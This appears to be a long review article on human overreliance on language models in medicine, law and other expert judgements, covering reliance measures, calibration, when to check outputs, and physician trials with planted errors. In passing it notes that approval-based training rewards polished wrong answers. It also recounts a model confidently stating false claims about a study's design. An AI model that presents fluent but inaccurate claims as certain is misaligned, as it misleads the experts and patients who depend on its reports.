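# Overreliance on Language Models in Consequential Expert Judgement

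## What reliance on a model's judgement means and how it is measured

A physician examines a patient with chest pain and concludes that he has strained a muscle. She types her findings into a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, and its output lists a blood clot in the lung as the more likely cause. She can order a scan or keep to her own diagnosis. The patient may die if she ignores a correct answer, while following a wrong one would lead to a needless scan and perhaps treatment with drugs that carry a risk of bleeding. Lawyers, judges, intelligence analysts and managers now face similar choices. These are all consequential expert judgements, meaning decisions that a trained person makes under uncertainty, where an error causes serious harm or loss.

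A language model builds its answer one word or fragment of a word at a time. It uses the physician's notes and the text generated so far to compute a probability for every possible next piece, selects one, appends it and repeats until the answer is complete. To make the model produce useful probabilities, the developer trains it on enormous quantities of text, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts the next piece well. Further training turns this predictor into an assistant. In one common method, people compare alternative answers and mark the one they prefer, a separate program learns to predict their preferences, and the developer adjusts the model towards answers that score highly. Developers also reward answers that a computer can check, such as working code, but a computer can rarely check a diagnosis or a legal opinion in this way. Much of the training therefore rewards text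 that people approve of. This works as well as it does because people usually approve of correct answers, but a rater who cannot spot an error will also reward a wrong answer that reads well. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, remark in passing that developers have optimised these systems to produce certain psychological reactions in people.

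### Trust and reliance

Reliance means acting on the model's output, for example by ordering a scan or changing a diagnosis in the chart. It is a behaviour that an observer can record, whereas trust is an attitude. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust roughly as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. In this account, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, and the intention leads to action only if circumstances allow. Workload, lack of time and confidence in one's own skill can all affect whether trust leads to reliance.

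People may rely on a model they distrust or reject an answer from one they trust. A physician with a full waiting room may follow a model she distrusts because checking its answer would take an hour. Another may think highly of the model and still reject its answer for a patient whose history she knows well. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats trust as neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) relied more on AI systems than on human experts, even though they trusted the experts more and complained that the systems fabricated information and were weak at mathematics.

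Appropriate reliance means following a model's advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is incorrect, case by case. Overreliance is accepting the model's output when it is wrong, or more readily than its accuracy warrants. For example, a physician overrelies if she misses a cancer she would have found by herself because the model reported a clear scan. Underreliance is rejecting the model's output when it is right and one's own judgement is wrong, as when the physician sends home a patient with a blood clot that the model had identified.

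*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) also counts it as overreliance when people hand over decisions they should have kept. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung et al., 2026) distinguishes delegation, in which people let a system act before they have seen its output, from adoption, in which they read the output and then decide what to do with it. The physician with the reply on her screen is deciding about adoption, as are most of the experts whose reliance researchers have tried to measure.

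### Origins in automation research

Psychologists and engineers drew these distinctions well before chatbots existed, for autopilots, ships and factory controls. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley divided how people deal with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse meant overreliance, which they said can lead people to monitor poorly and make biased decisions. Disuse meant neglecting automation that would have helped, often because of false alarms. For example, if a fault occurs in one hour out of a thousand, and an alarm that never misses it also sounds in one of every hundred faultless hours, the crew hears about ten false alarms for each real one and soon stops listening. Abuse meant that designers and managers automated a task without due regard for the people who must work alongside the machine.

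Lee and See collected cases of misuse and disuse. Pilots who trusted their autopilot failed to take manual control even as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

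Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice and discount evidence against it, became a research subject in its own right in the same period. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on work with the psychologist Kathleen Mosier, Skitka divides its effects into two kinds of error. A person makes an omission error when she misses a problem because the aid did not detect it. She makes a commission error when she follows the aid's instruction without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. A physician using a language model might make an omission error by never considering a diagnosis that the model's list leaves out, and would make a commission error by adopting a wrong diagnosis from that list.

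Skitka tested both kinds of error with 80 undergraduates at a simulated flight task. They tracked a moving target, watched gauges and a map, and had to respond to 100 events over eight trials. Some of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always accurate. On six events the aid stayed silent, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six others the aid gave an instruction that the other instruments contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. The group with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68, so the aid prevented more errors than it caused. Briefly trained students on a laboratory task tell us little about how often a physician would make either error, but the experiment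 shows that an aid can bias its users and still improve their overall performance. Seeing both effects requires the total score as well as the results on the twelve events where the aid failed, which on their own would suggest removing the aid.

Skitka could also tell from the gauges which response was correct, which is seldom so clear with language models. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a model's answer may be partly correct or concern a matter with no agreed answer, and its fluency and readiness to agree with the user can make it look more definite than it is. Reliance can be measured most clearly when a question has one right answer that someone can later establish, and the main measures assume such questions.

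### Two measures of reliance

Determining whether advice changed a decision requires knowing what the decision would have been without it. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) use a procedure from older research on human advisers, in which a person decides, sees the advice, and decides again. They exclude cases where the first decision already matches the advice, because an unchanged answer cannot show whether the person relied on the model or on herself. They then calculate two fractions from the remaining cases, where the first decision and the advice differ.

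*Relative AI reliance* is how often people switch when the model is right and they were wrong:

cases where the expert was wrong, the model was right and the expert switched ÷ all cases where the expert was wrong and the model was right

*Relative self-reliance* is how often people hold when they were right and the model is wrong:

cases where the expert was right, the model was wrong and the expert held ÷ all cases where the expert was right and the model was wrong

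Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance each range from 0 to 1. Low relative AI reliance indicates underreliance, and low relative self-reliance indicates overreliance. Someone who accepts everything the model produces scores 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance, while someone who never changes their initial answer scores the reverse.

Suppose an expert answers 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. Working alone, she gets 65 right, and the model gets 80 right. She then sees the model's answers and may revise her own.

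| Before the expert sees the advice | Cases | What she does | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 52 | Keeps her answer | 52 |
| Only the model right | 28 | Switches in 20, holds in 8 | 20 |
| Only the expert right | 13 | Holds in 5, switches in 8 | 5 |
| Neither right | 7 | Keeps her answer | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 77 |

Her relative AI reliance is 20/28, or 0.71, and her relative self-reliance is 5/13, or 0.38. By following the model's advice, she corrected 20 wrong answers and changed 8 right answers to wrong ones, which raised her score from 65 to 77. The model alone would have scored 80, so she falls short of the standard Schemmer and colleagues use, complementarity, in which expert and model together do better than either alone. In the disputed cases, she rejected eight correct recommendations and accepted eight wrong ones. The two fractions differ so much despite this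 even split because the model was right in 28 of the disputes and she was right in only 13. Schemmer and colleagues found the opposite pattern in real people when they asked online participants to spot fake hotel reviews with the help of plain AI advice. The scores were 0.30 and 0.72, meaning that the participants mostly rejected good advice.

Whether 0.38 reflects a failing on the expert's part depends on whether she had any means of telling the model's bad answers from its good ones. Schemmer and colleagues concede that if a model's errors follow no pattern a person could detect, the best policy is to follow whichever of the two is more accurate on average. An expert who did so here would side with the model in all 41 disputes and score 80, a better result for her patients, even though her relative self-reliance would be zero, the worst possible value. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for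 Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues that the usual definition of appropriate reliance lacks a formal statistical basis and can lead to contradictions. It instead defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the recommendation, and uses a perfectly rational decision-maker facing the same task as the benchmark. The loss from following the model too often or too rarely can then be measured separately from the loss from failing to tell good advice from bad. The two fractions remain useful for describing what the expert did, but judging whether she could reasonably have done otherwise requires further evidence about what she was able to see.

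### What agreement rates and questionnaires miss

Many studies report a simpler measure, the share of cases in which the final decision matches the model's. In the example this agreement rate is 87 per cent, made up of the 59 cases where the expert and the model agreed from the start and the 28 where she switched to the model's answer. Schoeffer and colleagues prove that the agreement rate only loosely constrains how accurate the final decisions are. If the model is right 80 per cent of the time and the agreement rate is 87 per cent, anywhere from 67 to 93 per cent of the final decisions can be correct.

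The whole spread comes from the 13 cases in which the expert's final answer goes against the model's. Starting from the model's 80 correct answers, her total would be 93 if she was right in all 13 and 67 if the model was. She was right in five and wrong in eight, so her total is 77. An expert who overrode the model just as often but picked the cases at random would average about 72, so this expert has some ability to tell when the model is wrong, which the agreement rate doesn't measure.

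Given the expert's final score, her agreement rate and the model's accuracy, the equations of Schoeffer and colleagues yield 72 correct acceptances, 15 wrong acceptances, 5 correct overrides and 8 wrong ones. They cannot show what she would have answered unaided. In eight of the 15 wrong acceptances, she had the right answer until the model's advice changed her mind. In the other seven, she had already made the mistake and the model confirmed it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found the field divided on how to count such cases. Ten used what the review calls the traditional view, which would count all 15 as overreliance, and ten used the measures of Schemmer and colleagues, which would count only the eight. Published rates of overreliance can therefore differ because of the counting rule alone.

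Questionnaires measure reliance in a decision even less directly. They usually ask for one rating of the whole system, whereas appropriate reliance depends on treating its good and bad answers differently. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of how far they relied on an AI system correlated only moderately with how often they followed its advice (0.425, where 1 is a perfect correlation), and accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in how often they did so. Even if the ratings had predicted agreement perfectly, they would have shared the gaps in that measure described above.

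Ratings can also mislead. Skitka's students guessed that their aid announced events correctly about 81 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94. In a survey, they would have appeared to trust the aid too little, even though they followed most of its wrong instructions. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants who received no feedback gave different ratings of deceptiveness to an assistant that always argued for the right answer and one that always argued for the wrong one, yet the two assistants persuaded them at rates that did not reliably differ. Records of real conversations with chatbots avoid the artificiality of a survey, but they show what users type next and usually not what they eventually decide, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) observes.

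The two-fraction method requires experts to give a first answer before they see the model's recommendation. Schoeffer and colleagues object that many real decisions never include this step, because the recommendation is already on the screen when the expert opens the file. Asking for a first answer may also anchor people to it, which would make them seem less willing to change their minds than they are at work. The fractions also leave out some successes on open-ended questions. In trivia tournaments run by Gor and colleagues, when teams of experienced players and their AI teammates had both started with wrong answers, the teams still reached the right one in 5.5 per cent of cases, and neither fraction counts these. Both fractions also weight all errors equally, so a missed clot counts the same as a needless scan.

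The largest gap is the shortage of experts among participants. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 tested novices, often on tasks unrelated to anything they knew or had at stake. Most measurements of appropriate reliance therefore come from people who had no professional knowledge to check the model's answer against.

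## What would make a model's output deserve reliance

A physician who consults a model about a blood clot has to decide whether to rely on its answer before anyone knows whether it is right. She has the strongest reason to rely on it when the model has a good record on similar patients, its stated confidence matches that record, it has the facts she has, and she can check the answer before acting. Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold.

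### A record on similar cases

A language model's track record justifies relying on it only for cases of the same kind, and its accuracy can drop sharply between cases that look alike to the user. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a model picked the right diagnosis every time in most test conditions. It was right in only four of nine trials for patients with moderate signs of Alzheimer-type decline and conflicting signs of depression. Nine trials are too few to estimate the accuracy rate precisely, but a physician who saw only the model's overall score would have had no warning of these errors.

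The same unevenness appears between subjects. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) gave 287 questions about events after 1 July 2026 to eight models that could search for evidence. On a scale where a perfect forecaster scores 100 and always answering 50 per cent scores 50, the models averaged 63.2 on health and 49.1 on culture.

Test cases also tend to be tidier than real ones. For *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) wrote a folder of synthetic financial documents and put 41 questions to six models, first with only the files that held the answer and then with the whole folder. Every model was less accurate with the whole folder, by between 4 and 18 percentage points. On the questions designed to need five linked look-ups, accuracy with the whole folder ranged from 38 to 71 per cent. These figures are approximate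 because his marking program rejected some correct answers for how the model had written them.

Hospitals faced this problem before language models arrived. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes a sepsis-prediction tool, made by the medical-records company Epic, that looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

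### Confidence that matches accuracy

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80 per cent of the answers it gives at 80 per cent confidence are correct. To measure this, researchers sort answers into bands by stated confidence, calculate the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each band by the number of answers in it. The result is the expected calibration error, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated model.

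Wang and colleagues measured calibration errors of 0.058 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 0.110 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Their probabilities were off by about 6 and 11 percentage points, although the two models' forecasts were almost equally accurate. With 287 questions in ten bands, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an error of around 0.05 by chance alone, so GPT-6 Astra's result is about as good as this test can show.

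The figures are much worse for other tasks. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least a 50 per cent chance of settling. It settled nine of the 87 that remained after the researchers removed flawed and already solved problems. Part of the gap comes from selection, since choosing problems with high estimates favours those whose estimates are too high. The model was also predicting its success before it started, rather than rating a finished answer.

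*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested the older GPT-5 on 500 medical exam questions, and the model did well on finished answers. The table compares stated confidence with accuracy in these studies. The two rows from Sánchez cover only answers at 90 per cent confidence or above, with the whole folder available.

| Source | Model | Task | Stated confidence | Correct |
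|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tahermazandarani and colleagues | GPT-5 | Medical exam questions | 80.9% | 82.8% |
| Sánchez | Claude Fable 5 | Financial documents | 93.5% | 88.9% |
| Sánchez | GPT-5.6 Sol | Financial documents | 98.4% | 81.4% |
| *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* | One language model | Alzheimer-type signs with signs of depression | 72.8% | 44.4% |
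| Khaitan and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Open conjectures | 61.7% | 10.3% |

Badly calibrated confidence can still help identify which answers are more likely to be correct. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra settled 23.5 per cent of the conjectures for which it had rated its confidence at 75 per cent or more, and 7.1 per cent of the rest. That difference would help a mathematician decide where to start, but a physician weighing the risks of a treatment needs to know whether the chance of harm is 60 per cent or 10 per cent.

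In some tests of medical diagnosis, models' stated confidence hardly varies. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) found that three models reported nearly the same confidence in their leading diagnosis for every case, including those on which the dermatologists disagreed. A clinic that sent only low-confidence cases to a specialist would miss many of the hard ones. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), models rated their leading diagnosis 4 or 5 out of 5 in at least 95.9 per cent of conversations. Their internal probabilities contained information that the rating a physician reads leaves out. When the patient asked only neutral follow-up questions, the models dropped 12.9 per cent of the diagnoses with the lowest internal probability and 2.0 per cent of those with the highest.

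High accuracy does not guarantee good calibration either. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from before the current generation on four-choice questions. Five had a worse average squared error than they would have had by guessing at random and reporting 25 per cent confidence each time, though some of the five were reasonably accurate. Conversely, in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 was only 41 per cent accurate on a proof task but had one of the three lowest calibration errors, at 0.13. An expert might work safely with such a model if she could tell from its low confidence which answers to discard.

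### The facts of the case

The model computes its answer from what the physician types. If she leaves out the patient's long flight last week, the probability it gives may be right for most patients who fit the description but badly wrong for this one. An expert who knows a relevant fact that the model wasn't given has good reason to depart from the model's answer, even when the model is more accurate on average. She can also add the fact and ask again.

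Developers can train a model to request missing information. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) describes a method in which the model estimates, before it answers, how often it would be right given the evidence so far, and requests more evidence when the estimate is low. On two sets of clinical cases and one of multi-step questions, models trained this way gave fewer wrong answers than models using rival methods. The training should help most when a description has a visible gap, such as a missing test result, and less when the description looks complete despite an omission, as it does without the flight.

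Tahermazandarani and colleagues tried to test whether models detect missing information by replacing the correct option in each exam question with "insufficient information". GPT-5 chose that option only 19.2 per cent of the time, and the older GPT-4o 38.2 per cent. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the description of the patient stayed intact, so a model that had worked out the right diagnosis would have found no true statement among the options. GPT-5's average confidence did fall, from 81 to 69 per cent, which suggests that its confidence partly reflected the difficulty even when it picked a wrong answer.

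### When to check

An expert can check an output most easily when it points to its evidence. Sánchez asks for "receipts", pointers from each claim to a passage that a third party can open and read. A citation does not meet this standard if nobody has confirmed that the passage supports the claim. While he was preparing his paper with Claude Fable 5, the model produced accurate tables of results and three false statements about the study's design, all in the same confident tone. He caught the errors by challenging inconsistencies in its account, and the model acknowledged them after he had checked the source documents. This is a single incident, but it shows that accurate numbers in an answer may be little evidence that the sentences around them are true.

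Checking everything would cancel much of the benefit of using a model, so the expert needs a rule for when a check is worth its price. Let *p* be the chance that the output is right, *d* the chance that a check catches an error if there is one, *L* the loss from acting on an error, and *c* the cost of the check. Without a check, the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *L*. A check removes the fraction *d* of it, so she should check when

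(1 − *p*) × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a lawyer asks a model whether a contract allows her client to withdraw. The model is right 98 per cent of the time on such questions, and a mistake would cost $50,000. A colleague's review costs $200 and would catch 90 per cent of errors. The review's expected saving is 0.02 × 0.9 × $50,000 = $900, which is more than its cost, so she should ask for it. She could skip it only if the model were right more than about 99.6 per cent of the time.

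She rarely knows *p* that well. Suppose she thinks it is probably 99.9 per cent, but sees one chance in ten that this contract is of an unfamiliar kind on which the model is right only 90 per cent of the time. If *p* were 99.9 per cent, the review would save an expected $45 and she would skip it. But her average estimate is 98.9 per cent, which raises the expected saving to about $490, so she would have the contract reviewed. Even a clean record may not reassure her, because she would need about 670 correct answers in a row on similar contracts to be 95 per cent confident that *p* exceeds 99.6 per cent.

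Poor calibration does the most harm when the stakes are moderate. If the mistake would cost $5,000, a lawyer who trusted GPT-5.6 Sol's average stated confidence of 98.4 per cent in the table would expect the review to save $72 and would skip it. At the model's actual accuracy of 81.4 per cent, the expected saving is $837.

A second model used as a reviewer catches fewer of the first model's errors than its own accuracy suggests, which lowers *d*. The six models in Sánchez's test tended to fail on the same questions. The correlation between their results was 0.43 under his original marking and 0.21 under a provisional remarking, whereas independent models would average about zero. The rule also assumes that a check never turns a right answer into a wrong one. If the reviewer wrongly overturned one correct answer in fifty, at the same $50,000 loss, the expected damage would be $980, more than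 the $900 saved.

### What a recommendation adds to a prediction

Even a correct probability does not tell the physician what to do. A recommendation joins a prediction to a weighing of outcomes, and the model's weighing may differ from hers. If *q* is the chance that the patient has an emergency, sending him home has an expected cost of *q* times the cost of a missed emergency, and referring him costs (1 − *q*) times the cost of a needless referral. Referral is better when

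*q* > cost of a needless referral ÷ (cost of a needless referral + cost of a missed emergency)

A physician who considers a missed emergency ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral should refer a patient when the risk of an emergency is above about 9 per cent. One who considers the two errors equally bad should refer only above 50 per cent. They could agree that a patient's risk is 20 per cent and still disagree about whether to refer him.

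In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) used this threshold to re-examine a failure of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service. Ramaswamy and colleagues had found earlier in 2026 that the service sent fewer than half of clear emergencies to hospital, advising some patients with life-threatening conditions to see a doctor within a day or two. Yamin and colleagues gave the same written cases, 64 versions of emergencies and 512 of non-emergencies, to six models, including GPT-5-mini, which reportedly ran the service. They asked each model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, for a decision. Comparing the two across many cases let them infer how much weight each model's decisions gave to a missed emergency relative to a needless referral.

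The models predicted emergencies well. Given one emergency and one non-emergency, they assigned the emergency a higher probability at least 95 per cent of the time. ChatGPT Health had caught 48 per cent of emergencies and needlessly referred about 10 per cent of other patients. Without instructions about priorities, the other model families in the main comparison caught 94 to 100 per cent and needlessly referred 12 to 28 per cent. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as serious as a needless referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly half.

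They conclude that the weighing explains much of the failure. It cannot explain all of it, because ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed at the same rate of needless referrals. The researchers also could not reproduce the service, whose instructions and safeguards are secret. The evidence on emergencies is also narrow, because the 64 emergencies were four underlying cases, each presented in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex.

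The models' implicit priorities differed from one model to another and changed with how much reasoning the researchers allowed, so a hospital cannot assume that a new version will keep the old priorities. Telling a model which priorities to use usually helped, though Claude models moved less than instructed and the smallest models barely moved without reasoning. Most of the models' probabilities were also poorly calibrated. Yamin and colleagues suggest that a hospital choose its own referral threshold from cases its clinicians have reviewed, which works as long as the model still ranks patients correctly.

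A physician who rejects a model's recommendation because she puts more weight on missed clots is not underrelying on its prediction. She can ask for the predicted probability and apply her own threshold.

### Track record, reasons and responsibility

A model could meet all these conditions without anyone being able to follow how it reached its answer. Some philosophers think a physician could still be justified in believing that answer. Reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman developed, holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) extends this to an expert and a model working together. It argues that a patient may accept their diagnosis if the joint process is reliable, even if the patient understands neither the expert nor the model.

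As evidence of reliability, Ferrario and colleagues consider past accuracy, whether the system measures the right thing, and whether the institution monitors it, trains its users and manages updates. Cases in which a person and the system together did better than either alone also count as evidence, but they are not required, since a physician who always defers to a perfect model cannot improve on it and still gets reliable answers. Ferrario and colleagues also want any gain weighed against the time and attention it takes.

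The main difficulty for this position is deciding which process the track record describes. The model that confused Alzheimer-type decline with depression was very reliable at diagnosis in general but unreliable at distinguishing those two conditions. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and a physician faces a practical version of it whenever her patient is slightly unusual.

Reasons that she can assess would help here because they concern this patient. If the model's reason is a swollen calf, she can examine the calf. But requiring such reasons would rule out reliance where a model might help most, on patterns that no physician can see. The requirement also assumes that she can judge the reasons. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Goldman asked how a novice can choose between experts who disagree, and considered their arguments, the agreement of other experts,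 credentials, signs of bias and track records. He warned that polish can make a coached witness seem better informed, and training on human approval rewards polish. Agreement adds little unless the experts reached their views independently, which Sánchez's six models did not appear to do. A track record is more useful because a novice can sometimes check it directly. For example, someone who doesn't understand the astronomy can see whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day.

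Wherever a model judges better than a specialist, she is in a position similar to a novice's, even in her own field. Linda Zagzebski argued in *Epistemic Authority* (2012) that an authority's belief should replace one's own reasons on the matter. Benjamin Lange, in *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), accepts that some AI systems qualify as artificial epistemic authorities but rejects replacement, because these systems are opaque and give few signs of failing. He thinks the user should count the output as one reason among her own. Doing so lowers her accuracy if her own reasons do not help her spot the model's errors. In the earlier example, the expert who weighed each answer scored 77 out of 100, but she would have scored 80 by simply deferring to the model.

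A third position draws on Richard Moran's account of testimony. In *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), he argues that a speaker gives the listener a reason to believe by taking responsibility for the truth of what she says. A colleague who recommends a scan takes that responsibility and can lose her licence. A model cannot take responsibility, so on this view it cannot testify, and its output is closer to an instrument reading. Sánchez makes the point in practical terms when he writes that the person who signs bears the consequences. The output may still deserve reliance, since physicians rely on thermometers, which cannot take responsibility either. But the physician cannot pass responsibility to the model as she might share it with a consultant.

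### Judgements without an agreed answer

People can check the prediction in Goldman's example by seeing whether the eclipse happens, but they can't check in this way whether a company should settle a lawsuit or whether a research paper is worth publishing. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that overreliance is harder to detect in such cases. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on tasks that are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers produced by AI agents. In the same year, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra settled nine open conjectures with proofs that a computer could check. A strong record on verifiable problems is therefore poor evidence of how well a model will do open-ended work, though early results from one group cannot show how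 long the gap will last.

Researchers often use expert opinion as the standard where no better one exists. The study of skin photographs counted a diagnosis as correct if at least one of three dermatologists had listed it. This method measures how often a model agrees with specialists, so it cannot show that the model is better than they are. It is also less informative where specialists disagree. When Yamin and colleagues treated the cases physicians had been unsure about as emergencies, the share of patient pairs that the models ranked correctly fell to between 88 and 94 per cent. Some of that fall may reflect the physicians' uncertainty.

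An expert can judge the parts of an open-ended recommendation separately. Advice to settle a lawsuit may cite precedents, which a lawyer can look up, and estimate the chance of winning, which the model's record of past forecasts could support. The advice also depends on how much the client values money compared with a public ruling, which the lawyer has to ask the client.

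## What people do when the model's advice is wrong

A physician is unlikely to check a model's answer unless something makes her doubt it. Researchers measure how often people doubt wrong answers by planting errors in a model's advice, so that they know which recommendations people should reject. Most of these experiments use students or paid online participants, but one used physicians and the kind of AI assistant they might consult at work.

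### Physicians and planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to work through six written cases. They could use their usual reference sources, and could consult or ignore recommendations from GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT.

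Half of the physicians received all six recommendations unaltered, while the other half received a version in which the researchers had inserted errors into three. Veeva's *Automation bias in physician LLM diagnostic reasoning*, which reproduces the trial's registration, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says trained doctors should be able to identify them. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each came from. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

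The group with unaltered recommendations scored 84.9 per cent on average, and the group with planted errors scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment the gap was 14.0 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases in the first group and 76.1 per cent in the second. NEJM Clinician, a digest from the publisher of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, reports that about 70 per cent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. The errors therefore probably lowered the scores of the doctors who read them by more than the average gap.

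Both groups had the model's advice, so the 14 points measure the difference between sound advice and partly unsound advice. The trial cannot show whether the bad advice left doctors worse off than no advice at all. If they would have scored 73 per cent by themselves, the errors only cancelled the benefit of the sound recommendations, but if they would have scored 84 per cent, the errors lowered their scores below what they would have achieved alone. The trial also had no group of doctors who had not taken the course. As José Daniel Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, it therefore shows that the course did not prevent the effect in these doctors, but not how much the course reduced it.

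In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that wrong information from a colleague has the same effect as wrong information from a model. José Daniel Sánchez's review describes an experiment that supports them. Researchers told physicians that the same incorrect advice came from either an AI system or a human expert, and it lowered their diagnostic accuracy to a similar extent in both cases. Doctors may therefore have a general weakness in how they take advice. A hospital would still have reason to treat the two sources differently, because a model's mistake can reach every doctor who uses it, while a colleague advises only a few.

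### Experience

The best-known evidence on whether experience protects people from wrong advice comes from a 2023 mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, which did not test a language model. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating of how suspicious the image looked. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so that the radiologists would trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

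| Readers | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were correct, so a hospital observing them on an ordinary day might have missed the effect of experience. The groups differed clearly only when the suggestions were wrong, and even the most experienced readers then got fewer than half of the images right.

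An aid can also mislead by failing to flag a problem, as in Skitka's omission errors. In an eye-tracking study that José Daniel Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the software missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71 per cent without the prompts and 39 per cent with them. The study is small, and its organisers deliberately included many software errors, but it has unaided readings, which the trial in Pakistan lacked.

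Other medical studies have similar findings. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that 223 health professionals were less accurate with wrong AI advice than without it. The review also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often, and that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. Experience probably helps because it gives doctors their own answer to compare with the model's. If so, it should help less when they read the model's answer first. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which even experienced clinicians deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming a judgement.

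### Cognitive surrender

Studies of the general public often include an unaided group. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 people, some in a university laboratory and some online. They call it *cognitive surrender* when a person adopts a model's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of her own intuition and reasoning. They distinguish this from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task to aid her own thinking, such as a sum to a calculator.

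Participants solved seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the model give the right answer on about half of the puzzles and the tempting wrong one on the rest, each with a short justification. People consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and followed its right answers 92.7 per cent of the time and its wrong answers 79.8 per cent of the time.

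The second figure overstates the model's influence, because many people would have reached the same wrong answer unaided. People who worked alone solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. Those with access to the model, whether or not they consulted it, solved 71.0 per cent when it was right and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by 14.3 points compared with working alone. If all of that fall came from the puzzles on which people opened the chat, then in about 27 of every 100 consultations people followed a wrong answer on a puzzle they would otherwise have solved. In roughly 53 more, they followed the wrong answer but would have made a mistake anyway. This estimate assumes that people were as likely to consult the model on puzzles they could solve as on puzzles they couldn't.

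Access to the model also raised people's confidence in their answers from 65.3 to 77.0 per cent, and their confidence did not reliably fall as the number of wrong answers rose. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to. Shaw and Nave treat following a wrong answer as a sign of surrender, but the experiments don't show how much people thought about the advice before following it. Someone who reads the justification, thinks about it and finds it convincing gives the same answer as someone who copies it.

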